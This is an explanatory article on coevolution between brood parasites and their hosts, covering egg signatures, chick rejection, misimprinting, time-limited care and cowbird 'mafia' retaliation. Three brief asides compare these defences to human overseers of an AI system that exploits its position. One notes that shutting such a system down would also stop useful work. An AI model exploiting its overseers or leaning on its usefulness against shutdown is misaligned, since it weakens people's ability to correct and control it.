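| Zitting cisticola | Distinct kinds | 90 | 40% | 15.2% |
| Tawny-flanked prinia | Continuously | 157 | About 50% | 34.7% |
| Croaking cisticola | Two kinds of colour, continuous pattern | 50 | About 50% | Over 35% |
| Red-faced cisticola | Continuously | 58 | About 50% | Over 35% |

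The estimates for zitting cisticolas and prinias use real cuckoo-finch eggs. For the other two hosts, Dixit and colleagues used eggs from other females as stand-ins. Such estimates depend on the underlying experiments. The 34.7% for prinias implies that prinias reject about 65% of cuckoo-finch eggs, well above the 49% that *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* predicted.

The zitting cisticolas rejected 51 of the 52 eggs that were of a different kind from their own, usually within a day. They kept 35 of the 38 that were of the same kind. This explains why the 40% acceptance rate in the trials overstates how often they would be fooled in nature. The researchers had to use whatever eggs were available, and 38 of 90 (42%) happened to match the host's kind. If the six kinds were equally common and the eggs arrived at random, only one in six (16.7%) would match. Reweighting the trial results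 to that proportion gives

$$\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{35}{38} + \frac{5}{6}\times\frac{1}{52} \approx 0.17$$

which is close to the researchers' own estimate of 15.2%. They got theirs by pairing randomly chosen cisticola eggs with 34 real cuckoo-finch eggs and predicting the response from how much the eggs differed.

Suppose a host keeps every egg of its own kind and rejects all others. If there are $n$ equally common kinds and the parasite lays at random, the parasite's egg matches with probability $1/n$. With six kinds, the host makes an acceptance error in 16.7% of parasitized nests. Across all nests, the error rate is $P/n$, where $P$ is the parasitism rate. If cuckoo-finches laid in 20% of nests, hosts would accept a parasite's egg in about 3.3% of all nests.

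Under this rule, a parasite's egg is more likely to match the host's when one kind of egg is much more common than the others. If half of all host females laid one kind, the rest were split evenly among the other five, and the parasites copied these proportions, the chance of a match would be $0.5^2 + 5 \times 0.1^2$, or 30%. The zitting cisticola's six kinds are roughly equally common.

A host that followed this rule would never throw out its own eggs, since they are all of one kind. The cisticolas did so once in the 90 trials, but with that many trials the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Dixit and colleagues also point out that the foreign egg in every nest may have drawn the bird's attention away from any odd-looking eggs of its own. From the differences between eggs in the same clutch, they estimated an error rate of 11.0%, the lowest of the four species, though only just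 below the croaking cisticola's.

Dixit and colleagues used simulations to test whether distinct kinds of egg could produce these low error rates. In one set, all hosts rejected any egg that differed from their own by more than a fixed threshold, and overall variation among eggs was the same with or without distinct kinds. When eggs come in distinct kinds, few fall between kinds. A host can therefore tolerate more variation in her own eggs without accepting many more parasitic eggs, until the threshold is wide enough to include the next kind. Distinct kinds helped only at intermediate thresholds, and they reduced acceptance errors without changing rejection errors.

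In the other set, hosts whose eggs came in two kinds judged only whether an egg was of their own kind. Half of all nests had a parasite's egg, and half of those eggs matched the host's kind, so acceptance errors occurred in a quarter of all nests. To match that rate of acceptance errors, hosts with continuously varying eggs would need a threshold so strict that about a third of their own eggs would fall outside it. Hosts with distinct kinds made no rejection errors, but only because the simulation was built on the assumption that they never see variation within their own clutch. That assumption is reasonable only if real birds ignore small differences within a kind, and the field results suggest that zitting cisticolas mostly do.

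Dixit and colleagues studied only four species, so they can't rule out that something else about zitting cisticolas explains their success. They argue that the obvious alternatives don't explain it well, because sharper discrimination or greater variety between females would probably reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Tests on other hosts whose eggs come in distinct kinds, such as the Daurian redstart with its blue or pink eggs, would help.

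Not all hosts lay distinct kinds of egg, even though these work well against parasites. The benefit depends on what the whole population lays, but evolution acts on individual females. Where parasites copy the existing kinds, a female that lays eggs that fall between them may do better than her neighbours. If enough females do this, the gaps fill in. Hosts may also benefit from more complex patterns, which are harder to copy and tend to vary continuously.

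### Laying more eggs, or choosing the right nest

Cuckoo-finches often lay more than one egg in the same nest. Spottiswoode, Tong and colleagues collected DNA from 196 cuckoo-finches in only 141 nests, some of which held three (*Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host–parasite coevolutionary arms race*, 2022). Martin Stevens and colleagues tested the effect on prinias in 2013. The larger the share of foreign eggs in a nest, the less likely the prinias were to reject them, and the more different an egg had to look before they did. The prinias were comparing eggs with a template of their own, so a learned template doesn't fully protect a host whose nest fills up with foreign eggs.

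Manna and colleagues found that great reed warblers respond in the same way. In *Foreign egg retention by avian hosts in repeated brood parasitism*, Moskat, Hauber and colleagues report that these warblers reject about a third of cuckoo eggs in Hungary and become less likely to reject them as nesting advances.

A parasite could also look for a nest where its egg would match. The predictions for drongos and cisticolas assume that it doesn't. This seems right for cuckoo-finches, which, as Folk explained, lay in prinia nests at random. The evidence for other parasites is less settled. *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy* supports nest choice in cuckoos, but it calls the general question of whether brood parasites choose nests this way unsolved.

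Signatures would protect drongos much less if cuckoos could choose nests with eggs that match their own. If each drongo nest has a 6.3% chance of accepting a particular cuckoo's egg, there is a 48% chance that at least one of ten nests would accept it. To take advantage of this, the cuckoo would need to know what her own egg looks like, find several nests at the right stage and inspect them without being attacked.

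### What parasites can't copy

Parasites may also be unable to copy some of their hosts' eggs. Some tawny-flanked prinias lay olive-green eggs, and these have become more common at the Zambian site. Cuckoo-finches should benefit from copying them, but none at the site is known to lay olive-green eggs.

Spottiswoode and colleagues think the reason is how cuckoo-finches inherit egg colour. Only female birds have a W chromosome, which they pass to their daughters. The researchers traced the maternal lines of cuckoo-finches through other DNA that only mothers pass on. Birds that used prinias and those that used cisticolas belonged to two lines that separated about 2.3 million years ago. Within each line, smaller branches matched particular kinds of egg. Among the birds that used prinias, one branch laid blue or white eggs and another laid red or white ones. The rest of their DNA showed no such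 division, so males and females raised by different hosts mate freely.

This arrangement helps the parasite because a daughter lays her mother's type of egg whichever host raised her father. Without it, a female might lay an egg suited to the wrong host. Spottiswoode and colleagues found cuckoo-finch eggs that mimicked those of a different host in five of 276 parasitised nests, and the nests' owners rejected or deserted all of them.

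But because most of the W chromosome doesn't mix with the father's genes, cuckoo-finches can't combine traits from different maternal lines. An olive-green egg needs both blue and red pigment, which occur in separate maternal lines. Prinias don't seem to have this problem. Among 121 females, egg type was unrelated to maternal line, which suggests that prinias inherit egg colour from both parents. In chickens, crossing a breed that lays blue eggs with one that lays red eggs can produce hens that lay olive-green ones.

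This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody has identified the genes that control egg colour in cuckoo-finches, and the usual method for finding such genes doesn't work on a chromosome that hardly mixes. Cuckoo-finches might also need more time, since the olive-green eggs have only recently become more common. *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* also suggests that maternal inheritance may explain why cuckoo-finch eggs have simpler patterns than prinia eggs, but it notes that the cuckoo-finch's closest relatives lay plain white eggs, so its patterns may have evolved more recently.

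Common cuckoos have a similar but looser constraint. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *Cuckoos* (2025) describes an analysis of about 300 of their genomes, which found that the egg's background colour is inherited almost entirely from the mother. It also found that a gene possibly involved in egg colour had moved onto the W chromosome from elsewhere in the genome. The markings depend more on genes from both parents, so new combinations can still arise. Maternal inheritance may therefore slow improvements in the cuckoo's mimicry without stopping them.

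Theory doesn't settle whether hosts or parasites win in the end. According to *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching*, models predict a stable match between parasite and host eggs, a stable mismatch, or endless cycles, depending on their assumptions about inheritance and other pressures on the eggs.

Some hosts may already have escaped parasitism. The rattling cisticola has fairly varied eggs and is fairly good at spotting foreign ones. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* suggests that cuckoo-finches once used it as a host at the Zambian site, as they still do elsewhere in Africa, and that it escaped by combining these two defences. Such defences may not last once the parasite has gone, because varied eggs can be less well camouflaged or less well protected from the sun. The eggs of the village weaver, an African host of the diederik cuckoo, have become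 less varied where people have introduced the bird to places without that cuckoo.

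## Why do hosts that reject eggs still feed cuckoo chicks?

Reed warblers sometimes reject an egg for fairly small differences, yet they will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own. When Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, the parents fed that chick too.

Some biologists think that hosts can't safely learn to recognise their chicks. Others think that too few cuckoo chicks hatch for a defence against them to evolve. Kilner said in an interview (Sridhar 2017, *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*) that researchers still don't know exactly why reed warblers don't reject cuckoo chicks, though she thought they were getting closer to an answer.

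### Learning from the wrong chick

In 1993 Arnon Lotem, who had studied great reed warblers in Nagano, argued that learning to recognize offspring works well for eggs but badly for chicks. If a cuckoo lays in a young warbler's first clutch, some of the warbler's own eggs remain beside the cuckoo's. She may learn to recognize both kinds as hers, but she will not learn to reject her own.

Suppose a host learned to recognise chicks the way she learns to recognise eggs, from her first brood. If that brood is parasitised, the cuckoo usually hatches first and evicts everything else, so it is the only chick she gets to know. She misimprints, learning the cuckoo's appearance as that of her own young. When her own chicks hatch the following year, they look wrong to her, and she rejects them and every later brood.

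A small example with 100 females that each have four broods shows how much harm this does. Cuckoos lay in 20% of nests, and a nest without a cuckoo produces three young warblers. Some females accept everything all their lives, while others accept everything in their first nest, learn what they saw there, and reject anything unfamiliar from then on.

Suppose that rejecting a cuckoo's egg saves two of the host's young. Rejecting a cuckoo chick saves none of the current brood, which is already dead, but it may leave the host time to nest again. Suppose the chance to nest again produces half a host chick on average.

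| What the females do | Young from first broods | Young from the next three broods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg and chick | 240 | 720 | 960 |
| Learn their eggs from the first clutch | 240 | 816 | 1,056 |
| Learn their chicks from the first brood | 240 | 600 | 840 |

Of the 100 females that learn to recognise their chicks, 80 see their own young first and gain 24 young between them by rejecting cuckoos later. The other 20 first see only a cuckoo, so they later reject all their own chicks and lose 144 young between them. When females learn to recognise their eggs instead, the 80 that start with an unparasitised clutch gain 96 young, and the other 20 do no worse than if they had never learned.

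Changing how common cuckoos are doesn't rescue chick learning. Let $p$ be the parasitism rate, $x$ the number of young in a normal brood and $s$ the value of getting rid of a cuckoo chick. In any later brood, the chance that a female has learned correctly and now has a cuckoo is $(1-p)p$. The chance that she has learned the cuckoo and now has her own young is $p(1-p)$. Learning therefore pays only if

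$$(1-p)\,p\,s > p\,(1-p)\,x$$

which reduces to $s > x$. Getting rid of one cuckoo chick would have to be worth more than a whole brood of the female's own young. With a cuckoo that evicts its nestmates, the most she can usually hope for is a chance at one replacement brood.

The danger is much smaller when the parasite's chick grows up beside the host's, because a first-time parent also sees her own young. This fits what biologists knew in 1993, when most evidence of hosts rejecting chicks came from parasites whose chicks share the nest with the host's. A human overseer might make the mistake Lotem described if the first system they worked with was already exploiting them and they took its behaviour as normal.

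However, the result depends heavily on when learning stops. If a female keeps learning through her second brood, she will reject her own young only if both nests held a cuckoo. The condition then becomes $(1-p)s > px$. At a parasitism rate of 20%, learning is beneficial if getting rid of a cuckoo chick is worth more than 0.75 of a chick, and at 6% the threshold falls to 0.19. But a short-lived bird then has few broods left in which to use what she has learned.

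The argument also assumes that hosts have to learn what their chicks look like. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that a bird with an inherited template can't misimprint, and that in many host species first-year birds often reject foreign eggs, with no sign that older females do it better. The evidence is mixed, though, since experience mattered in Lotem's own experiments, and *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports that older hosts refine their egg rejection during laying. All these findings concern eggs, and a bird could inherit a template for its eggs but still have to learn what its chicks look like.

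### When few cuckoos reach hatching

In *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, Grim (2006) offers a different explanation, the rare-parasite hypothesis. He argues that hosts which reject eggs remove most cuckoos before they hatch, leaving too few cuckoo chicks for selection to favour a second defence. He doubts that rejecting a foreign chick is too hard for hosts, because nearly all groups of birds have abilities they could use to do it.

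In the same example, a host that keeps every cuckoo egg will have a cuckoo chick in 20% of its nests. Rejecting those chicks gains it an average of 0.1 young per nest, which makes up for its mistakes if it rejects no more than one in 24 of its own broods. If the host already rejects 80% of cuckoo eggs, only 4% of its nests will hold a cuckoo chick. The gain from rejecting chicks then falls to 0.02 young per nest, and the limit on mistakes falls to one brood in 136.

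Britton (2009), in *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, used a population model to show how one defence can prevent another from evolving, which he calls strategy-blocking. The model compares hosts that have no defence with hosts that reject eggs, chicks or both. Richer environments support more hosts, which in turn support more cuckoos. With values chosen for reed warblers, undefended hosts do best when cuckoos are rare, and egg rejecters when cuckoos are common. Chick rejecters sometimes do better than undefended hosts, but they are not the best type at any level of parasitism the hosts can survive.

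When the model uses values for superb fairy-wrens, chick rejection does best and prevents egg rejection from evolving. A fairy-wren that deserts a cuckoo chick has a better chance of raising another brood in the same season, because Australian breeding seasons are longer and its eggs hatch sooner. The model also allows for hosts that use both defences. Britton expected them where hosts breed quickly relative to their death rate and the environment is rich, although he knew of no example.

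Both Grim and Britton would expect chick rejection mainly in hosts that fail to reject cuckoo eggs. The clearest cases of chick rejection fit this pattern. Fairy-wrens keep the eggs of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, their main parasite. Gerygones keep bronze-cuckoo eggs too, perhaps because the eggs are dark and hard to see inside a domed nest. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports that cuckoos had laid in 30 of 190 fan-tailed gerygone nests in New Caledonia, and that the hosts accepted the cuckoo eggs every time.

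Reed warblers fit this explanation less well. At Wicken Fen they reject only about a fifth of real cuckoo eggs, which leaves most of them to hatch. Warblers may have rejected many more eggs before cuckoos evolved good mimicry, but that wouldn't explain why chick rejection hasn't spread since then. There may not have been enough time, or cuckoos may be rare for other reasons.

### How one chick gets a brood's worth of food

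A young cuckoo needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers, and it has to get this from parents that are used to feeding several chicks. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, worked out how it does so. Reed warblers use both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear to decide how much food to bring. Using both signals gives them more information about the brood's hunger than either would alone.

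A lone cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, so it looks less hungry than a brood. It compensates by calling very fast. A single warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a whole brood about 3.6 times, while a cuckoo chick calls 5.6 times.

Davies, Kilner and Noble had already tested the effect of these calls with the blackbird and thrush chicks. These chicks are about as big as a young cuckoo, but the warblers brought each one only about as much food as they would bring a single warbler chick, so size alone did not make them feed it like a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played the calls of a cuckoo or of a warbler brood, the parents fed the chick as fast as they would feed a cuckoo.

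Kilner told Sridhar she had found that cuckoos have no special trick for getting food and just use the rules by which parents and chicks already communicate. Another species, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, makes up for being alone in a different way, with bare patches of skin on its wings that look like the open mouths of other chicks.

We might also expect a warbler chick to call faster than its hunger justifies. But it probably gains less from this than a cuckoo chick does, because it has to share any extra food with its nestmates.

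Begging explains how the cuckoo gets enough to eat once the host accepts it, but not why the host accepts it. The warblers didn't throw out the blackbird and thrush chicks, even though these begged much less effectively. However, strong begging might make a host slower to give up on a chick it would otherwise desert.

### Hosts that do reject chicks

Langmore, Hunt and Kilner's *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* gave early evidence that hosts of evicting cuckoos can reject chicks. Superb fairy-wrens deserted 40% of nests containing a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and every nest containing a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses fairy-wrens only occasionally. They never deserted their own broods.

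The wrens' main cue is a chick alone in the nest. They can use it without learning what their own chicks look like, so it isn't vulnerable to misimprinting. The cue can still mislead them, because fairy-wrens often reject their own chick if only one egg hatches, according to the magazine *Africa – Birds & Birding*. Langmore and colleagues were presumably considering broods with more than one chick.

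Experience seems to make this mistake less common, since established breeders are better at telling a cuckoo from a lone chick of their own. Fairy-wrens also breed cooperatively, with extra birds helping at the nest, which may make a new breeder less likely to learn to recognize a cuckoo chick as its own. Fairy-wrens reject more chicks in years with more cuckoos, as the threshold rule for eggs would predict.

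Langmore and Kilner (2010) argue in *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* that the wrens rely on deserting cuckoo chicks, even though this comes too late to save their own brood, because the cuckoos usually get past their less demanding defences.

Gerygones do better by acting sooner. Biologists had seen hosts desert, underfeed or peck a parasite's chick, but Grim credits two studies of Australian gerygones with the first evidence of hosts removing live ones. The parents picked up little bronze-cuckoo chicks in their bills and dropped them outside the nest. In one study, they sometimes threw out their own young too. In the other, they removed none of their own and got rid of the cuckoo before it could evict the hosts' eggs or chicks, though the sample was small.

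This does not necessarily refute Lotem. A gerygone that removes a cuckoo in time can save most of her brood, but the benefit is still no more than a full brood. By the calculation above, she would still do badly if she learned to recognize her chicks from a first brood in which she saw only a cuckoo. But the cuckoo chicks that the gerygones removed had hatched shortly after the gerygones' own. The parents could have learned from their own chicks in the same nest or used an inherited template. Grim thinks learning is unlikely because the parents had so little time with their own chicks, but he says the evidence is inconclusive.

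It isn't clear what gerygones notice either. Fan-tailed gerygones in New Caledonia have pale chicks and dark chicks, sometimes in the same brood. Parents usually throw out a cuckoo within a day of its hatching, and *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* found that they never threw out their own young. The researchers estimated from photographs how newly hatched chicks would look to a bird. In these estimates, pale and dark gerygone chicks differed more from each other than cuckoo chicks did from the gerygone chicks they matched.

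A parent that relied on sight alone should therefore make mistakes, especially in a mixed brood. The parents may also use smell or sound, although the begging calls that other hosts recognise usually take three or four days to develop. The colour comparison included only three cuckoo chicks, so it may have missed a visual difference that the parents use.

### Cuckoo chicks that look like the host's

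Once hosts reject odd-looking chicks, cuckoo chicks should evolve to look more like the host's, as cuckoo eggs have. This appears to have happened in Australia. *Visual mimicry of host nestlings by cuckoos* reports that the chicks of three bronze-cuckoo species closely resemble their hosts' young, even though those hosts look quite different from one another. The researchers judged the match by what the hosts can see. Noh, Gloag and Langmore, in *True recognition of nestlings by hosts selects for mimetic cuckoo chicks*, also attribute the resemblance to hosts that recognise their own young.

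Chick mimicry may also explain why Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks survive in more fairy-wren nests than shining bronze-cuckoo chicks do. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos specialise in fairy-wrens, so they have had more opportunity to evolve chicks that look like the host's. But Grim points out that host and parasite chicks can look alike for reasons unrelated to parasitism, so a resemblance doesn't prove mimicry.

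Good mimicry can also make a host look undiscriminating. A bird that accepts every cuckoo chick in the wild might reject a less convincing one, so researchers have to alter the chicks or swap in other species to test this. Grim suspects that biologists have overlooked other cases because rejecting a chick can take much longer than throwing out an egg. A host may bring less food or poorer food, or may desert the chick just before it leaves the nest, by which time researchers in many studies had stopped watching.

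### How coots learn which chicks are theirs

The American coot, a water bird, shows that learning to recognise chicks can work when the first to hatch are reliably the parents' own. Its parasites are other coots, which lay a few eggs in their neighbours' nests as well as raising their own broods. About half of a brood starves in a typical year, so a surviving parasitic chick usually takes the place of one of the host's young.

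Coots lay about nine eggs, which hatch over several days. According to Science News, the first three chicks are typically the host's own. Parasites add their eggs only after the host has started laying, so their chicks tend to hatch later. *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject* (Shizuka and Lyon, 2010) tested whether parents use this order to learn which chicks are theirs.

Researchers took eggs from nests in British Columbia as the chicks began to break the shell, hatched them in incubators and tagged the chicks. On the first day, parents in one group of nests got only their own chicks, while parents in another group got only chicks from a different family. From then on, the researchers returned each of the parents' own chicks together with a foreign chick of the same age. All the foreign chicks in a nest were siblings.

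Parents that met their own chicks on the first day attacked the foreign chicks that came later, while parents that met foreign chicks first favoured them and drove off their own. All the chicks were coots and looked the same to people, so the parents made a finer distinction than a warbler would need to spot a cuckoo chick.

*How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* (2020) calls this kind of mistake a template error, in which the bird can tell the chicks apart but compares them with the wrong ones. In a perceptual error, the alternative, the template is right but the bird can't see the difference. Better eyesight would help with a perceptual error, but it wouldn't help a coot that has learned to recognize the wrong family's chicks, and might even make the coot better at rejecting its own young.

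The experiment confirms that the mistake at the centre of Lotem's argument can happen, but not that the risk of it stopped reed warblers from rejecting cuckoo chicks. In Lotem's model a mistake lasts for life, whereas a coot's lasts for one season because, as UC Santa Cruz's *Soap opera in the marsh* explains, coots learn to recognise their chicks afresh each year. The 2020 paper calculated the benefits of several ways of learning and found that these benefits don't fully explain why coots start again every year.

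Relearning what its chicks look like each year wouldn't help a reed warbler much. The cuckoo usually hatches first, so a warbler that learned from the first chick would learn to recognize the cuckoo as its own nearly every time it failed to reject a cuckoo egg.

### Deserting a cuckoo without recognising it

In one Czech population, reed warblers deserted 15.8% of 57 lone cuckoo chicks, even though warblers there accept any chick that researchers put in the nest. In *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, Grim (2006) tested what makes them desert.

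Warbler chicks leave the nest after 11 or 12 days, but a cuckoo chick stays for 17 to 21. The parents might stop feeding it because they are exhausted, there is only one chick, or they have been feeding at the nest for too long. To separate these possibilities, Grim swapped warbler broods of different ages between nests. Parents that got younger chicks had to feed for four or five days longer than usual, while those that got older chicks could stop sooner. Other nests kept their own brood or got one of the same age. He did this with broods of four and with single chicks, which need less than half the food of a normal brood even when the parents feed them for longer.

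| Time the parents had to feed | Four-chick broods deserted | Single chicks deserted |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than usual | 3 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
| Normal or shorter | None | None |

The second row covers 78 nests. If exhaustion caused desertion, the warblers should have deserted prolonged four-chick broods more often than prolonged single-chick ones. If they were reacting to a lone chick, they should also have deserted some single chicks at the other nests. Grim concluded that the cue was time. With only six desertions, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of brood size, but exhaustion is a poor explanation for desertion by parents that had only one small chick to feed.

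The sudden swap to younger-looking chicks probably didn't trigger the desertions, because the parents typically waited three to six days before deserting. Parents whose chicks suddenly looked older never deserted.

The warblers deserted their own species' chicks after an average of 12.1 days and cuckoos after 14.6. Strong begging may have persuaded some parents to keep feeding the cuckoo for longer. Or the parents may have stopped feeding both at about the same age, and the cuckoo, which weighs around 50 grams compared with a warbler chick's 10, may have survived longer without food.

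A time limit needs no template, so the bird can't misimprint. It also seems to cause few mistakes. None of the 78 pairs with a normal or shorter period of care deserted, although the true desertion rate could be as high as about 4%. *A recognition-free mechanism for reliable rejection of brood parasites* (2007) also describes such desertion as a reliable way to reject parasites. People could similarly limit an AI system by capping how long it runs, without judging whether its behaviour is exploitative.

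The rule saves much less than rejecting an egg. By the time a warbler gives up, it has lost its brood and done about a third of the work of raising the cuckoo. But it avoids feeding the cuckoo for about another month.

Grim thinks common cuckoos can't easily evolve a way around the time limit. Their chicks already seem to grow as fast as the warblers' feeding allows, and probably can't leave the nest before they are 16 or 17 days old because their feet are too weak to grip the reeds. Even so, the warblers raised 21 of the 27 broods that needed extra time, and most cuckoo chicks in the area survived past the limit too. Parents there vary in how long they will keep feeding, and Grim suggests that cuckoos may not have been using this population long enough for stricter limits to spread. Few researchers elsewhere have followed cuckoo chicks to this age, so we don't know how many other reed warblers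 have a time limit.

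## Why do some hosts keep a parasite they could remove?

A host may recognise a parasite's egg and still keep it, as Lindholm's reed warblers at Llangorse Lake did when getting rid of it meant abandoning the clutch. A host may also keep the egg because the parasite would retaliate if it were removed. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that parasites check on their eggs and destroy the nests of hosts that have thrown them out, an idea now called the mafia hypothesis.

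Suppose a host that keeps the parasite loses a share $s$ of its brood, while one that removes it loses the whole clutch to retaliation with probability $q$. If we ignore later nests, removal pays only if

$$1 - q > 1 - s$$

which reduces to $q < s$. A common cuckoo chick destroys the whole brood, so $s$ is 1 and the host has nothing to lose by resisting. The threat can work only if the parasite's chick usually leaves some of the host's young alive, as cowbirds and great spotted cuckoos may do. An overseer who finds an AI system exploiting its position faces a similar calculation if shutting the system down would also stop useful work.

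### Ransacked warbler nests

The best evidence for retaliation comes from the prothonotary warbler, a North American songbird that nests in holes and nearly always accepts cowbird eggs. In the swamps of southern Illinois, Jeffrey Hoover had put warbler nest boxes on greased poles to keep out predators, and more than 95% of the nests succeeded, with or without a cowbird. In 2002 he and his colleagues removed the cowbird eggs from 50 such nests, and only 60% succeeded.

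Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, followed this up with an experiment at 182 nests, each belonging to a different pair. They controlled cowbirds' access by narrowing the entrance hole from 44 mm across to 32 mm, which is wide enough for a warbler but too narrow for a cowbird.

| Cowbird eggs | Could cowbirds get in? | Nests | Ransacked |
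|---|---|---|---|
| Laid, then removed by the researchers | Yes | 46 | 56% |
| None laid | Yes | 72 | 20% |
| Laid and left in place | Yes | 32 | 6% |
| Laid, then removed by the researchers | Only until incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| None laid | Never | 16 | 0% |

Where cowbirds could return, nests that had lost their cowbird eggs produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests that kept them. Nests that kept a cowbird egg still produced fewer warblers than nests cowbirds could never enter, but keeping the egg did much less harm than removing it when cowbirds could return.

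Nobody saw what damaged the nests. The warblers probably didn't desert because they noticed missing eggs, since they should then have deserted the nests with narrowed entrances too. Cowbirds are also the most likely culprits because all 17 accessible nests that warblers started after the cowbirds had stopped laying escaped damage.

The 20% figure for nests without cowbird eggs suggests a different tactic, called farming. A cowbird that finds a nest too late to use it can destroy the clutch, wait for the hosts to build a new nest, and lay in that one. Hoover and Robinson found cowbird eggs in 85% of 20 replacement nests, compared with 36% of other nests from the same period.

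Hoover and Robinson argue that farming alone can't explain their results, because it should affect nests that never had a cowbird egg at least as often as nests from which they had removed one. This is reasonable, but cowbirds had certainly found every nest they had laid in, and may never have found some of the others. A cowbird that farms by destroying any nest without a cowbird egg would therefore ransack more of the nests that had lost one, even if it never punished hosts. Either way, the warbler protects its nest by keeping the egg.

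Stephen Rothstein, who did the catbird experiments, told Science News (*Mafia Cowbirds*) that he would have bet against retaliation before Hoover and Robinson's study, and that he wanted more direct evidence, such as video. He also warned that the result might not hold for hosts that nest in more ordinary circumstances (Beeland, 2007, *Study documents evidence of 'mafia' behavior in cowbirds*). A cowbird can easily find a nest box again, while most hosts build hidden, open nests. Hoover and Robinson also followed only one nest per pair, so they don't know how many young each pair raised over the season.

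### Cuckoos that farm

Common cuckoos can benefit from farming because it doesn't require the parasite's chick to spare the host's young. Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2024), in *Video evidence that cuckoos farm their hosts by ejecting nestlings*, filmed a female cuckoo throwing all seven chicks out of a Daurian redstart nest in under a minute. Two days later the parents were building again about five metres away. The new nest soon held a cuckoo's egg, probably from the same female, since the researchers never saw more than one in that part of the site. A predator took the clutch, so she gained nothing.

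*Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes footage of another species removing chicks from the nests of two songbirds in south-west China. One chick crawled back into its nest on the ground and survived. Neither nest had held a cuckoo's egg during the weeks of monitoring, which counts against retaliation. But the researchers also didn't record a replacement nest with a cuckoo's egg, so the case for farming is weaker here than for the redstarts.

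### No sign of retaliation against juncos

Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, looked for retaliation in records of the dark-eyed junco, a songbird. Between 1990 and 2012, researchers at a field station in Virginia had removed cowbird eggs from 116 junco nests and left them in 46. If cowbirds retaliated against egg removal, those 116 nests should have done worse. Instead, they were more likely than the other 46 to fledge at least one junco, and did about as well as the 1,539 nests that cowbirds had never laid in.

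The comparison with nests that kept the cowbird egg is weak evidence against retaliation. Only 5 of those 46 nests fledged any juncos, so removing the egg could have been the better choice even if cowbirds destroyed some nests in revenge. The comparison with unparasitised nests is more informative, because if cowbirds had often retaliated, the nests that lost their cowbird eggs should have failed more often than nests that never had any.

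Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Rodents and other predators could reach the junco nests, which would make a modest amount of retaliation hard to detect, while greased poles had protected the warblers. The junco researchers also removed cowbird eggs opportunistically, for other purposes, and had no comparison group of nests from which they removed a junco egg instead. Cowbirds reached the site only in the 1960s, and the juncos there accept their eggs, so selection for retaliation may have been weak.

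Turner and colleagues suggest that retaliation may also be local, or limited to certain females. The nest records include six possible cowbird attacks, but researchers had removed a cowbird egg in only two of those cases. Elsewhere, catbirds and robins regularly throw out cowbird eggs, which would be surprising if cowbirds everywhere punished hosts for it. But Turner and colleagues also cite a study in which fewer song sparrow eggs hatched after researchers removed the cowbird's egg.

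### When retaliation benefits the parasite

Destroying a nest doesn't bring back the egg that the host threw out. For retaliation to evolve, the parasite has to gain something later.

Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, modelled how this could happen. Some parasites in their model move on when a host rejects their egg. Others destroy the nest, wait for the host to lay again and return with a second egg. Some hosts accept at once, while others hold out, which means that they reject the first egg and accept only after a parasite has destroyed their nest. (The model also includes hosts that always reject, but they never do better than those that hold out.)

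Let $a$ be the share of hosts that accept at once. A parasite that moves on has a share $a$ of its eggs accepted. A retaliator eventually gets one egg accepted in every nest, but has to lay two eggs for each host that holds out. It therefore lays an average of $2 - a$ eggs per nest, and hosts accept a share $1/(2-a)$ of them. Keeping watch on nests may take time, so suppose a retaliator lays only $k$ times as many eggs in a season as a parasite that moves on. Retaliation then pays when

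$$\frac{k}{2-a} > a$$

If retaliators lay 90% as many eggs as non-retaliators ($k = 0.9$), they do better until about 68% of hosts accept immediately. Above that, too few hosts resist at first to make retaliation worth the extra effort.

The host's best choice depends on how many parasites retaliate. Let $m$ be the chance that a foreign egg comes from a retaliator, $n$ the cost of raising the parasite's chick and $r$ the cost of laying a new clutch. Accepting at once costs $n$. Holding out costs nothing if the parasite moves on and $n + r$ if it retaliates, so holding out pays when

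$$m < \frac{n}{n+r}$$

If a host loses two young by raising the parasite and one by laying again, it should keep removing parasite eggs as long as fewer than two-thirds of them come from parasites that retaliate.

These two conditions produce a cycle. While retaliators are rare, hosts that hold out do best and become common. Retaliation then becomes worthwhile and spreads, until hosts do better by accepting at once. When nearly every host accepts, retaliators waste effort checking nests and decline, and holding out becomes worthwhile again. At a certain mix of strategies the proportions stay constant, but any small disturbance starts the cycle.

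The cycle depends on hosts changing their response after an attack, since a retaliator gains nothing if the host rejects the second egg too. The parasite also has to return to the same host. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) discusses a rival model in which retaliators were no more likely than other parasites to return, and hosts did best by always rejecting.

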